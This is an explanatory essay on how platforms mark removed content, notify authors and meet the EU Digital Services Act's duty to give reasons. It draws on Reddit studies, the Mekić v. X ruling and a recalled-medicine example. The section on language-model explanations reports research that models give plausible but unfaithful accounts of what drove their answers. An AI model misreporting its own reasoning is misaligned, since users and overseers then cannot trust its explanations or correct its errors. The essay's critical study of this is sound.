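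A link to the complaint can reveal as much as the placeholder's own text. A German company complained that searches for its name with the words "suspected fraud" produced results linking the two. According to TorrentFreak's *Court Orders Google to Remove Links to Takedown Notice* (2017), Google removed the results under a court order, then added a notice that it had removed one, with a link to the request on Lumen. Readers could learn from the complaint what the company wanted to hide, and a court ordered Google to take down the link.

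Copyright complaints have a similar problem, because a list of the addresses of pirated films is also a guide to finding them. Hacking But Legal's *Lumen's Quiet Veto on DMCA Abuse Investigations* recounts how Lumen responded in 2020 by showing only the website's domain, not the exact address, in its public copies. Readers who want the full notice must supply an email address to get a single-use link, and they can get only one notice every 24 hours, according to Lumen's *Researchers*. Researchers can apply for wider access. Critics complained that these restrictions made abuse of takedown notices harder to investigate, and they probably do. But unlike a single public text, this design gives casual visitors little they can misuse while giving investigators the detail they need.

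### What bystanders learn from explanations

Moderators on some Reddit forums supplement the "[removed]" placeholder with a pinned public comment explaining why they took the post down. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2024), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, studied how these explanations affect other people in the thread. They searched two large forums for pinned comments containing any of 95 typical phrases, and found 257 explanations on r/AskReddit and 379 on r/science in June 2022. They couldn't see who had read a thread, so they treated everyone who commented in it, except the author of the removed post, as a witness.

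They compared the witnesses with forum members who had not commented in any such thread. First, a statistical model used each person's earlier activity to estimate how likely they were to be a witness. The data included how often they posted, how many of their posts moderators had removed, and the words they used. The researchers then grouped people with similar probabilities, which left 4,842 witnesses and 146,922 others on r/AskReddit, and 4,890 and 176,324 on r/science. Within each group they calculated:

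effect = (average change among witnesses) − (average change among the others)

Witnesses posted more over the next six months, with an average effect of 0.453 on r/AskReddit and 0.025 on r/science. If the unit is posts per day, as it is for the earlier activity, that means about one extra post every two days on r/AskReddit and one every forty days on r/science. Comments also made up a larger share of what witnesses posted, by 19 and 22 percentage points. But moderators removed about the same share of their submissions (posts that start a thread) as before, with estimated effects of 0.000 and 0.001, neither statistically significant.

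The rise in posting may have little to do with the explanations. By definition, every witness was active on the forum in June 2022. The others needed only to have posted in the previous six months, and the researchers gave each a randomly chosen start date in June. Some had probably lost interest by then. Matching people on their earlier activity reduces this difference but doesn't remove it, so witnesses might have posted more than the others even without seeing an explanation.

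The researchers also acknowledge that some witnesses may have left the thread before the explanation appeared. The size of the dataset is unclear. The abstract gives 85.5 million posts, but the summary table adds up to 5.8 million. The table also lists fewer r/science posts than there are r/science users in the analysis.

The result on removals gives little support to the hope that public explanations teach bystanders the rules. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that people may have learned the one rule mentioned and kept breaking others. They also could not compare software with people, because bots wrote all the explanations on r/AskReddit and human moderators wrote all those on r/science. The study did not include threads with a bare placeholder, so it doesn't show whether "[removed]" alone would have had a different effect.

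### Does visible removal backfire?

A platform might worry that a gap makes people curious about what used to fill it, and this does happen. In 2013 French intelligence officials pressed a Wikipedia volunteer to delete an article about a military radio station. Another editor restored it, news of the pressure spread, and the article became the most viewed page on the French-language Wikipedia for a time. This is called the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

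Much of the systematic evidence comes from China. In an interview with Stanford CIS, the political scientist Margaret Roberts said that visible censorship signals that a government has something to hide and can draw people towards what is hidden. She also described a different mechanism, which she and Will Hobbs studied after China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Many Instagram users in China got around the block by downloading virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through another country. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads.

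Instagram lost users in China after the block. In a sample of posts tagged with a location in mainland China, the number of daily users fell from 6,368 to 3,376. But people who had installed a VPN to keep looking at photos could also reach other banned sites. New Twitter accounts in China rose by more than 600% on the day of the block, and views of banned Chinese-language Wikipedia pages jumped. Most of the new Twitter users first followed entertainers and athletes, and within days some were discussing the Hong Kong protests. The cause was mainly habit, since users noticed the block when a service they used every day stopped working. A line of grey text in a comment thread is a much smaller disruption, so the lesson for placeholders is limited.

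In a survey experiment by Wong and Liang, Chinese respondents found a piece of news more credible when they believed the state had censored it, and awareness of censorship made them less willing to seek the government's help. If platform removals work the same way, a tombstone over a false health rumour could make the rumour more believable to people who had already heard it. Readers may think a platform has less to hide than a government, though.

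Other studies suggest that people can get used to visible removal. Yang's *Essays on Censorship and Public Opinion in Authoritarian Regimes* (2024) analysed about 28 million censored posts and found that Chinese censors also remove a great deal of non-political material. In two survey experiments, respondents who saw examples of both political and non-political censorship expressed more support for censorship and for the regime than those who saw only political examples, according to PoliSciData's summary, *Censoring the Small Stuff*. Frequent placeholders on spam and insults might similarly make readers less suspicious of the occasional one on a political post. That would reduce backlash but also make abuse easier to miss.

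Discovering hidden control seems to be worse for trust than being told. For *Knowing Is Disturbing*, researchers gave people in China information about normally concealed digital control. Their positive emotions fell sharply, and their negative ones rose slightly. Bruns's (2026) conference notes, *User Experiences of Censorship in China*, summarise Wenqing Cheng's surveys of about 780 users of the social network Weibo. Notifications of censorship were associated with more trust in algorithms, and shadowbans with less. These are correlations, and Chinese respondents may self-censor when asked about censorship.

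None of these studies randomly varied whether readers saw a placeholder or nothing. The Chinese evidence still suggests that small, routine notices are unlikely to cause a general backlash. Curiosity is a greater risk when many people already want the content or a powerful person asked for its removal, and the public also has the most reason to know about the removal in those cases.

### Two placeholders for the recall comment

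The platform could leave this text under the drug video:

> This comment is no longer available.

It is accurate and almost useless, because it doesn't rule out any of the usual explanations for a missing comment. A reader who takes the tablets would probably scroll past. A better version would be:

> We removed this comment on 14 May at 19:42 under our rule on medical misinformation. Software made this decision, and no person has checked it. The author can appeal, and we are keeping a copy until the appeal period ends. The medicines regulator publishes official safety warnings on its website.

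The second text shows who acted, when, under which rule, and what happened to the comment. It doesn't repeat the claim or name the woman who made it. The link to the regulator is the most useful part for readers because it leads them to the recall. It would be just as useful if the comment had been a hoax, so the platform can add it without knowing whether its software was right.

The sentence about software also matters because, without it, readers might take "medical misinformation" as the verdict of someone who had looked into the claim. If the author wins her appeal three days later, the platform should restore the comment with a line giving the dates it was removed and restored, so that later readers can see how long the warning was missing.

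## Notices and explanations to the author

The woman who warned about the recalled tablets can contest the removal only if the platform tells her about it and gives enough detail for her to see that the dispute is about the recall. Most research on removal notices is about Reddit, where each forum's volunteer moderators decide whether to explain a removal. They often post the explanation as a public comment, which researchers can collect.

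### What authors understand

Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed Reddit users about the removal of their posts within hours, while they still remembered it. Their software picked forums at random, collected 10,000 posts less than 12 hours old, and waited three hours to give moderators time to act. It then sent a private message, with a link to the post, to everyone in the sample whose post moderators had removed. The researchers repeated this for a week. About 8% of the people contacted filled in the survey, and 907 responses remained after the researchers discarded unusable ones.

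Forty-two per cent of respondents first heard of the removal through the survey invitation. Sixty per cent thought the removal unfair and 24% thought it fair. The researchers also sorted 849 free-text answers by theme and found that 37% of people did not understand why their post was removed, 29% were frustrated, and 18% accepted the removal as appropriate. Accepting a removal did not always mean learning a rule, since this last group included self-described trolls who had expected to lose the post and a man who keeps posting in a football team's forum because he hates the team. Only 3% wrote that they now had a better idea of how to post successfully.

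People with a grievance had more reason to reply, so the survey may overstate discontent. The researchers also did not check whether the removals were correct, and some of the 37% may have been confused because they had broken no rule.

Forty per cent of respondents said they had received an explanation. They were more likely to think the removal was fair, after the researchers controlled for age, gender, education and experience on Reddit (a standardised coefficient of 0.38, where 0 means no relationship). They were also slightly more likely to expect to post in the forum again (0.09). People who learned something new from the explanation tended to see the removal as fairer (0.20). The format of the explanation (a comment, a private message or a short tag on the post) made no detectable difference, and neither did whether it seemed to come from a person or a bot. Almost three in ten recipients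 couldn't tell whether a person or a bot had written to them.

People who had read the forum's rules before posting were less likely to find the removal fair (−0.31), presumably because they had tried to comply and their posts were removed anyway. Telling them to read the guidelines gives them no new information.

### What people do after an explanation

What people expect to do a few hours after a removal may differ from what they do. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert studied behaviour in a 2019 analysis of 32 million Reddit posts (the abstract is quoted at the start of the forum thread *Transparency in moderation really matters*). They used topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to identify what the explanations covered. Many explanations taught the norms of the forum. *The Benefits of Explainable Content Moderation*, a blog summary of the paper, gives the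 examples of titles that did not describe the post and duplicate posts.

People who got an explanation had lower odds of having a later post removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. According to the blog summary, an explanation sometimes discouraged people from posting again, while people whose posts were removed silently kept posting as long as they didn't notice. A platform that judges itself by its number of posts might therefore prefer to remove posts without notice, even if its moderators then have to keep removing the same kind of post.

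In *Balancing Acts*, Shan and Qiu (2026) studied about 10,000 users and more than 99,000 posts in 40 Reddit communities. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in users after a removal with changes in other users over the same period. After a removal, people broke fewer rules and their later posts received more upvotes, which the researchers took as a sign of quality. Alsup (2026) reports in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, the University of Florida's account of the research, that these effects were stronger when users received explanations or guidelines. In the abstract, Shan and Qiu list only repeated removals and seeing other people's removals as strengthening the effect, so explanations were probably not their main result. Their finding about other people's removals is also in tension with the bystander study by Jhaver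 and colleagues, in which users who saw public explanations had about the same share of later submissions removed as before.

### Bots, teams and named moderators

*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of removal explanations. It covers 11.8 million explanations that moderators posted on Reddit between January 2021 and December 2025, addressed to 9.3 million users in 61,261 forums. It classifies the senders as bots, moderation teams' shared accounts, or moderators' personal accounts.

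For each user, they then computed a score between 0 and 1 for withdrawal, which they call self-censorship:

withdrawal = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.443 × (x + 1.846))), where x = log(posts after the removal ÷ (posts before it + 1))

The extra 1 counts the removed post itself. If someone with nine earlier posts in the period writes ten afterwards, x is 0 and she scores 0.07. If she writes two, she scores 0.42, and if she writes one, 0.66. The researchers placed the midpoint of the curve so that a score above 0.5 requires a steeper fall than 95% of Reddit users show from month to month.

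A similar score for resistance stays near zero unless moderators act against about half of what the person posts later. Compliance is what remains:

compliance = (1 − withdrawal) × (1 − resistance)

The name overstates what the formula measures. Someone who changes nothing, keeps posting and is rarely caught again scores about 0.93. Our commenter broke no rule, but she would count as compliant if she ignored the removal of her recall warning and went on writing about gardening.

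Users scored higher on compliance and lower on withdrawal after a message from a bot than after one from either kind of human account.

| | Bots | Team accounts | Personal accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 10,163,786 | 557,065 | 1,074,185 |
| Share about account requirements | 55% | 18% | 15% |
| Share about harmful or illegal content | 0.5% | 7% | 4% |
| Mean withdrawal, compared with bots | – | 0.085 higher | 0.072 higher |
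| Mean compliance, compared with bots | – | 0.078 lower | 0.045 lower |

Zhou and colleagues think people take a bot's message less personally because it looks like a rule applied to everyone. They suggest that a team account is the most discouraging sender because it seems neither human nor automatic, so an appeal looks hopeless. Both ideas are plausible, but they observed only behaviour and did not ask anyone how the messages felt.

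### Why cause remains unsettled

One reason for doubt is that more than half of the bots' messages in the table concerned account requirements, such as a minimum account age or minimum karma, the score Reddit users earn from other people's votes. These users had often written nothing objectionable, and many needed only to wait. Someone told that their account is three days too new has less reason to leave than someone a moderator accuses of abuse.

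The mix of reasons does not fully explain the gap between bots and people, which appeared within every category of violation and was widest for harmful content. But software and people deal with different cases even within a category. Filters catch posts that match a pattern, which leaves moderators with reports and arguments. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) found that 76% of actions by moderation bots removed content, compared with 29% by human moderators.

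Zhou and colleagues' method of identifying bots adds some noise. They classified any moderator with "bot" or "auto" in the username as a bot, so a volunteer called "botanist" would have counted as one, and a bot with an ordinary name would have counted as a person. They acknowledge this problem and that an observational study cannot establish causes. Their data include only removals that came with an explanation, so the study cannot show whether explaining a removal works better than not explaining it.

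Studies that compare explained with unexplained removals have a selection problem, because moderators choose whom to write to. In a MetaFilter discussion of the 32-million-post paper, also titled *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), a moderator of two large Reddit forums said they had become more selective about explanations to save time and sanity, partly because some users argue with every decision. Another participant asked whether explanations change people or whether moderators have become good at spotting the cases that will go well.

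Comparing people who received an explanation with people who did not could badly mislead. Suppose a moderator removes posts by 100 people, 50 who seem sincere and 50 who seem to be looking for a fight. She explains the removal only to those who seem sincere. Ten of them break a rule again, as do 30 of the others. The people who received an explanation reoffended at a third of the rate of the others. That gap could appear even if her explanations had no effect. Statistical controls for earlier behaviour reduce this error, but they don't account for anything the moderator noticed in the post and the researchers did not measure.

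Shan and Qiu's comparison over time controls for constant differences between people. It is weaker if a removal tends to follow an unusually bad week, since most people's next week would be better anyway. The Facebook study of automatic deletion avoided this problem by comparing people on either side of a cut-off, but it could not separate the warning's effect from that of the deletion that came with it.

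*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) is the closest thing to a controlled test of these notices, though it evaluates advice given before any removal. The Reddit feature it studies shows people a forum's requirements while they are still writing. Compared with a control group, people who had the feature submitted 13% fewer posts, but 5.8% more of their posts stayed up. Removals by AutoModerator, Reddit's rule-based filter, fell by 35%. Removals by human moderators did not change significantly overall, although moderators were 17.7% more likely to remove the posts of people who still submitted. Perhaps the advice helped people satisfy the filter but not the moderators. The experiment shows that specific information about rules can change what people post, at least where software can check the rule.

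A platform could test its notices by sending the same text under either a bot's name or a person's, chosen at random. It could separately vary whether the text links to the guidelines or names the rule and passage involved.

### What a useful explanation contains

The author first needs to know which item the platform removed. Someone who comments twenty times a day can't tell which comment "your comment was removed" refers to. The platform should quote the comment or link to a copy that only its author can see, because she may not remember her exact words and needs them to defend the comment.

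A notice should also state the rule that the content broke. *Common sense or censorship* reports an experiment in which 2,870 people from representative samples in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal saw deletions with no explanation, a link to the community guidelines, or a specific explanation. The Social Science Research Council summarizes the resulting advice as giving specific reasons and avoiding general ones. In their review of the same experiment, Zhou and colleagues add that sending people to generic guidelines made the deletion seem less fair. The participants were members of the public who had not just lost a post of their own, but the Reddit survey of people who had is consistent with this, since explanations seemed fair when they gave new information.

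A correct label can be too broad to show the author what someone objected to. In the Discourse thread, a participant complained that the forum's automated message about flagged posts gave too little reason. Someone replied that it does include the type of flag, such as off-topic, spam or inappropriate. The complainant answered that "inappropriate" could use a lot more structure.

A notice should identify the passage that broke a rule as well as the rule itself. The rule alone may be enough for a post with a badly formatted title, but someone whose four-paragraph comment broke a rule on medical claims needs to know which claim was at fault. Naming the passage also makes it easier for the author to prove that the platform made a mistake. If the notice points to her sentence about a recall, for example, she knows to send the regulator's announcement. Without that detail, she might apologise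 for her tone instead.

Platforms should tell an author whether a person has looked at the post, because an appeal makes more sense if no human has read it yet. One respondent to the 2019 survey complained, "Sometimes there is no human to see why it was removed." Signing an automatic message with a first name hides the lack of human involvement. Platforms shouldn't choose a signature for its effect on behaviour, because the evidence that people behave better after hearing from a bot is weak and mostly concerns routine messages.

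Finally, the notice should tell the author what she can do next. She might correct the post and resubmit it, wait until her account is old enough, or appeal, and the notice should state the deadline and what evidence would help. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, a moderator usually replies to a removed comment with an explanation of how to appeal. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) also mentions that a third removal within six months brings a temporary ban there. Notices should include such consequences, since an author on her second removal has more reason to appeal. EU law requires notices to include some of this information.

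Explanations take time if people have to write them. One moderator in the MetaFilter thread thought that explaining every removal to prevent a fifth of future ones would not reduce the workload. In Georgia Tech's *Cleaning Up the Community*, Jhaver also asked whether it was fair to expect this work of volunteers. Alsup reports that moderators removed over 204 million Reddit posts in the first half of 2025, or more than a million a day. At that scale software has to write most of the explanations, which is easier to accept because neither 2019 study found a clear advantage for human ones.

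### When detail backfires

Zhou and colleagues also compared the language of the explanations with what users did next. Longer, more elaborate messages went with more resistance, and the relationship was much steeper for harmful or illegal content (a slope of 0.90) than for account requirements (0.19). The same contrast appeared for concrete, specific wording (0.66 against 0.13) and for references to numbers and the community at large (1.14 against 0.34). The paper describes the model as linear in one place and logistic in another, so the direction of these slopes is more informative than their size.

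Reasoned argument, marked by words such as "because" and "therefore", was associated with more resistance to messages about account requirements and less to messages about formatting. The researchers infer that reasons help when the rule is clear and the author can fix the problem, for example by adding a missing date to a title. Someone who posted a threat can't correct it in the same way, and may read a long message as a lecture or an invitation to argue. Short messages with a friendly, community-minded tone were associated with less resistance to removals for harmful content.

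These are also correlations, and moderators may write the longest messages in the worst cases. A moderator who has already removed four posts by the same person is likely to write more when removing the fifth. Only 33 of the 480 combinations of language and context remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The harmful category also combines copyright infringement with malicious posts and sexual content involving minors, offences that call for quite different messages.

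The findings justify keeping a notice about a threat short, but not leaving out the rule or the right to appeal. The software may have mistaken a song lyric or a quotation for a threat, and the person who posted it needs the same facts as anybody else. The platform can drop the persuasion, such as paragraphs on why the community values respect.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models seem to make it practical to explain every removal, because they can write a specific, polite explanation for each one at little cost. However, the reason in the explanation may not be why the content was removed.

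A platform could have a classifier remove a comment, then give the comment and the verdict to a separate model that writes a justification. The second model had no part in the decision and will usually write a reasonable-sounding case for whatever verdict it receives, including a wrong one. Alternatively, the same model could both classify the comment and explain its decision. Models can also misreport what influenced their own answers, so this approach may be less safe than it looks.

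*Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests whether the concepts in a question that most affect a model's answer are the ones the model mentions when it explains that answer. Using three models and two sets of questions, it finds explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, meaning they leave out or misstate what drove the answer. It warns that such explanations can make people overconfident in the model's decisions.

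*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the case of a model that writes notices for somebody else's classifier. Each prompt stated a decision that had already been made and asked the model only to justify it. The quality of the justifications varied with the person's demographic group. The study did not test moderation, and its measure of faithfulness is rough because it relies only on the models' outputs. If the pattern carries over, two people whose identical comments were removed for the same reason might get notices of different quality. The paper also reviews work by Lanham and colleagues, who found that models' written reasoning often becomes less faithful as models get larger, so platforms can't assume that a newer model will fix this.

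A fluent explanation can misstate why a classifier removed a comment. The recall comment scored 0.97 against a cut-off of 0.95, and a model asked to justify the removal might write, "Your comment advised people to return their medicine, which could lead them to stop necessary treatment." The platform could check this by deleting the advice from the comment and running the classifier again. If the score falls only to 0.96, but falls to 0.41 when the platform deletes "because of contamination" instead, the advice had almost nothing to do with the removal. An author who believed the notice would repost the warning without the advice, have it removed again, and reasonably conclude that the platform was censoring the recall.

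Running this check before each notice requires a few extra classifications per removal. The check is imperfect because two phrases may matter only in combination, and deleting a passage from a comment may confuse the classifier. If no single passage changes the result much, the platform should explain that in the notice rather than guess.

Even an accurate account of what affected the score may not expose a mistake. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick asked people to judge whether social media posts were toxic, with advice from an unreliable model. Showing them which features of a post the advice was based on did not help them spot the model's errors. But these people were judging strangers' posts. An author knows what she meant and often has the evidence available, so she may make better use of a highlighted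 phrase, though the experiment didn't test this.

The safest approach is to fill most of the notice from the record of the decision, as a platform can do for a placeholder. A language model could still translate the notice or simplify the rule's wording, since a person can check that text once and reuse it for every removal under that rule.

### Two notices for the recall comment

Many authors receive something like this:

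> Your comment was removed because it goes against our Community Guidelines. Please review the guidelines to avoid further action on your account.

The woman can't tell which comment the platform means or what was wrong with it. If she reads the guidelines, she will find dozens of rules, and her comment complies with all of them. The threat of further action may teach her to stop posting about medicines. The platform could have written:

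> On 14 May at 19:42 our software removed your comment under "How blood-pressure tablets work" because it classified the comment as medical misinformation. No person has checked this decision. You wrote: "The regulator recalled batch 4471 of these tablets today because of contamination. If your box is from that batch, take it back to a pharmacy." The words "because of contamination" affected the result most. We remove health claims that contradict official guidance, but our software may not include guidance from the past few days. If your comment repeats an official warning, you can reply with a link to it and a person will check it tonight. The removal does not count against your account while we check.

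The sentence about recent guidance is the most useful because the author can learn from it how the software might have gone wrong and what evidence would prove the mistake. The platform can send it with every removal under this rule without knowing about the recall. The promise to check that night also matters because some readers will take another tablet in the morning. A seller of fake cures might use the highlighted words to rewrite an advert, so the platform could leave that line out for accounts that have repeatedly broken the rule.

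The better notice is also about five times as long, and Zhou and colleagues found that longer messages were associated with more resistance (a slope of 0.80) in the category that includes potential misinformation. But their measure counts repeated moderation, regardless of whether the user or the platform was right, so the woman would score as more resistant if she posted her warning again and the software removed it again. The platform can still put only the first paragraph and the appeal button in the alert on her phone, and show the rest when she opens it.

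## The EU duty to give reasons, and its American counterpart

A platform that removes the recall comment in the EU must tell its author why. Article 17 of the DSA (official text, Council of the EU) requires "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when a hosting service restricts something a user posted. A hosting service is any business that stores material for its users, so the duty applies to a small local forum as well as to YouTube.

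### Which decisions need a statement

A platform owes a statement of reasons when it removes, blocks or demotes a post, or cuts the money the post earns. It also owes one when it suspends part of its service or closes an account. Someone whose video stays online but loses its advertising income should get the same kind of explanation as someone whose video is removed.

Under Article 17, a platform must give reasons only when it restricts content because it considers the content illegal or incompatible with its terms. If a ranking system puts a comment at the bottom of the page because few people are likely to react to it, the platform does not have to give the author a reason.

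It is less clear whether a platform must give a statement of reasons when it demotes a borderline post. The platform could argue that the post is compatible with its terms, so no statement is required. The post's author could reply that Article 14 requires platforms to set out in their terms any restrictions they impose on users' content, so a post demoted under one of those restrictions is incompatible with the terms. The author's reading seems better to me, since a platform could otherwise avoid explaining a demotion by calling the post borderline.

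The recitals, the numbered passages of the DSA's preamble, also favour a broad reading. They help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own. In the text reproduced by Prighter's *Recital 55*, restricted visibility includes demotion in rankings or recommendations, limiting who can reach a post, and blocking a user from a community "without the user being aware ('shadow banning')". A platform can therefore still use ghost bans, search bans and downtiering, but it must give the user a statement of reasons if it imposes them for a breach of its rules.

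Article 17 has three main exceptions. A platform needn't write to someone whose contact details it lacks. It also needn't give reasons for restricting "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which Recital 55 links to manipulation such as bots and fake accounts. This exception covers a spammer with 500 accounts, but not a persistent harasser or someone who keeps repeating a false health rumour. Article 17 also doesn't apply when an authority orders the removal of illegal content. Article 9 then requires the platform to tell the user about the order and give reasons, subject to national rules on criminal procedure.

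The platform must send the statement no later than the day the restriction starts. It can't delay it for a week to mislead a suspected phisher unless the commercial spam exception applies. A randomised trial that withheld statements from some users would break the same rule, so a platform would have to run it outside the EU.

### What the statement must contain

| Article 17 requires | For the recall comment |
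|---|---|
| The type of restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration | Removal in every country, with no end date |
| The facts relied on, including whether someone reported the content | The comment's text, which the platform found without a report |
| Any use of automated means to find the content or decide | Software did both |
| For illegal content, the law and why the content breaks it | Nothing, because the platform relied on its own rules |
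| For a breach of the platform's terms, the clause and why the content breaks it | The medical misinformation rule and the claim that conflicts with it |
| How to challenge the decision | A complaint to the platform, an outside dispute body, or a court |

The statement must also be as precise as reasonably possible, and clear enough for the user to use those remedies. A message that reads only "goes against our Community Guidelines" fails on almost every row of the table. Even the fuller notice drafted for the woman above leaves out where the removal applies, whether anyone reported her, and that she can go to a dispute body or a court.

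Article 17 doesn't expressly require the platform to quote the comment or identify the offending passage. A commenter could argue that she can't contest a removal without knowing which comment was removed. The argument for identifying the passage is weaker, since a platform may say that its classifier can't reliably isolate one.

### From the notice to an outside decision

Suppose the woman gets a proper statement on 14 May. Under Article 20, she can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months, until mid-November or later. If her complaint gives the platform good grounds to think its decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on her complaint, and software can't make it alone.

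The six-month period for complaining starts on the day the platform informs the user. If the platform secretly demotes a post, the period never begins, so the author can't miss the deadline, but she still has to discover the demotion before she can complain.

Small firms are exempt from Article 20, so a forum run by a firm with fewer than 50 staff and modest revenue doesn't have to provide a complaints system, but it must still explain a removal.

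If the platform rejects her complaint, it must give its reasons and tell her about out-of-court dispute settlement. Under Article 21 she can choose any dispute settlement body certified by a national regulator, and she doesn't have to complain to the platform first. The procedure must be free or nearly free for her. If she wins, the platform pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she doesn't have to pay the platform's costs unless she clearly acted in bad faith.

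The body normally has 90 days from receiving her case to decide, or up to 180 if the case is highly complex. If she filed on 21 May, a decision within the normal limit could come as late as 19 August, well after readers would have finished the recalled tablets. The platform must take part in good faith, but the body can't force it to restore the comment. Only a court could do that, and she can sue at any stage.

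### How often appeals succeed

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) summarises figures on the DSA's first two years that the European Commission published in February 2026. Users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, nearly 50 million. Out-of-court bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases.

A 30% reversal rate covers only the decisions that users appeal, so it isn't the error rate for all decisions. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, and many whose posts are removed never appeal. At 21 million a day, the EU database receives 165 million statements of reasons in about eight days, so users contest only a small share of decisions.

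The cases that reach outside bodies are an even more selected group. Appeals Centre Europe reports that between April 2025 and March 2026 it disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. It disagreed in 52% of cases about removed content and 63% of cases about potentially harmful content that a platform had left up. It had nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. In Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up* (2026), the centre says it received 23 cases on its first day in November 2024 and 128 on 28 May 2026.

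The bodies can decide little without seeing the disputed post. According to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, the centre received no content from YouTube between November 2024 and August 2025, and could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. YouTube replied that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards YouTube needed before sharing user data. If our author's statement of reasons quoted her comment, she could supply the text herself.

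### Danny Mekić against X

In October 2023 the Dutch legal academic and privacy activist Danny Mekić posted on X about criticism of an EU proposal to scan private chats for child abuse material. Other users then told him they could no longer find his account. X had not notified him. He sued without a lawyer, using a European procedure for claims of up to €5,000.

The judgment of the Amsterdam District Court (2024) sets out what X sent him. On 15 October he received an automatic reply that did not mention a restriction. X wrote that on 14 November it had sent him a general description of its systems for detecting child sexual exploitation, but it could not prove that the message had arrived. In January 2024 its lawyers confirmed that his post had triggered a temporary restriction and that X had found no violation.

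X argued that it had met its duty with these three messages and could not be expected to write to everyone on a platform of its size. The judge rejected both arguments. None of the messages included instructions for challenging the restriction, and the judge thought the DSA required more of large platforms. X had also argued that Article 17 covers specific posts, not whole accounts. The judge replied that reducing the visibility of an account also reduces the visibility of its posts.

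The judge found that X had breached Article 17, but refused to declare this formally or to order X to give its reasons, because Mekić had already learned the reason through the lawsuit and no longer had an interest in either. The judge did declare that X had broken its contract with Mekić, and awarded him €162.43 in costs and $1.87 in damages, a refund for about six days of his $9.68 monthly subscription. X also had to give him an effective point of contact or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000.

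A platform therefore lost the argument over Article 17 but paid nothing for the breach. If other courts do the same, platforms can ignore the duty and send reasons only to those who sue, which is far cheaper than writing to everybody. Damages for the missing notice itself would weaken that incentive. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024), a commentary, compares the award with the €27,279.03 that a Belgian court gave the politician Tom Vandendriessche after Meta secretly restricted his visibility. That case rested on privacy law because the events predated the DSA.

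Leerssen also thinks Mekić's restriction was unusually easy to prove, since anyone could search for his name and fail to find him, whereas a demotion in people's feeds may leave no such evidence. Some national courts may also not hear such claims, since Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, writes that the case law has not settled whether individuals can enforce the Act against platforms in court.

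Techdirt, a technology news site, objected that the ruling forces sites to explain themselves to trolls and effectively outlaws shadowbans, including those aimed at malicious users. That is broadly correct, apart from the exception for commercial spam. Leerssen accepts that explanations can help spammers and criminals evade detection and are costly at scale, but he considers the problem mostly theoretical while platforms still leave so many users uninformed. The Mekić case supports his view. X's safeguards for journalists and researchers did not stop its software from treating a policy argument as suspected child abuse material, and X confirmed the restriction only after Mekić sued.

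### Where privacy law helps and where it gets in the way

Mekić brought a separate case under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. X eventually handed over notes from its internal moderation system, Guano, with large parts blacked out as trade secrets. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the uncensored notes and checked X's objections section by section.

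X lost on most of them. It could not explain how showing this user the "not suitable for work" labels on his own account would help anyone evade moderation. It also had to disclose labels from its spam filter and advertising system. The court let X withhold employees' names. It also let X withhold the exact times of automated actions, because bot operators could use them to measure how fast the defences respond. By that reasoning, a platform could tell our author that it removed her comment on 14 May and leave out "19:42". According to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026), X faced a penalty of €4,000 for each day it failed to comply.

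The access request revealed internal labels that a statement of reasons doesn't have to include, but it took about two and a half years. A user must also know to ask for the data, whereas a platform must send a statement of reasons unprompted.

Privacy law also limits what a statement can reveal. Under Article 17, a platform may name the person who reported a post only where strictly necessary. If a neighbour reported the recall comment, the woman can learn that somebody complained, but she doesn't need the neighbour's name to prove that the recall is real. In a copyright dispute, however, she may need to know who claims to own the work.

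The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* in September 2026. They cover the personal data that platforms process in reports, statements of reasons and complaints. The board also writes that using a recommender system to show people particular content may count as a "decision" under Article 22 of the GDPR, notably where it can have serious consequences. That article restricts significant decisions made entirely by software, and people subject to them can often ask for human review.

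This could matter for authors whom Article 17 does not cover. If a ranking system stops recommending a freelance musician's songs, she may lose most of her income even though nobody thinks she broke a rule. She gets no statement of reasons, but she might have a claim under privacy law. The board's wording is cautious and concerns how content is presented to users, so a court would still have to decide whether it also covers the person whose content disappears from view.

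### Meta's new appeal form

The Commission supervises the largest platforms directly. It opened a DSA investigation into Facebook and Instagram in April 2024 and announced preliminary findings in October 2025. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the Commission's complaint that users appealing a decision apparently could not explain why they disagreed or attach evidence. In the recall case, a user could appeal but would have no way to include the link to the regulator's announcement.

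The Commission also objected to the forms for reporting illegal content. EU DisinfoLab's *Your report is important to us* found that people saw a long list of categories, such as harassment and hate speech, before the option to report something as illegal. Choosing one of those categories led only to a report under Meta's own rules. The difference matters because someone who reports illegal content under Article 16 has a right to learn the platform's decision and how to challenge it.

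Meta denied breaking the law. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*, a senior EU official said the case was partly about "moderation that has gone too far".

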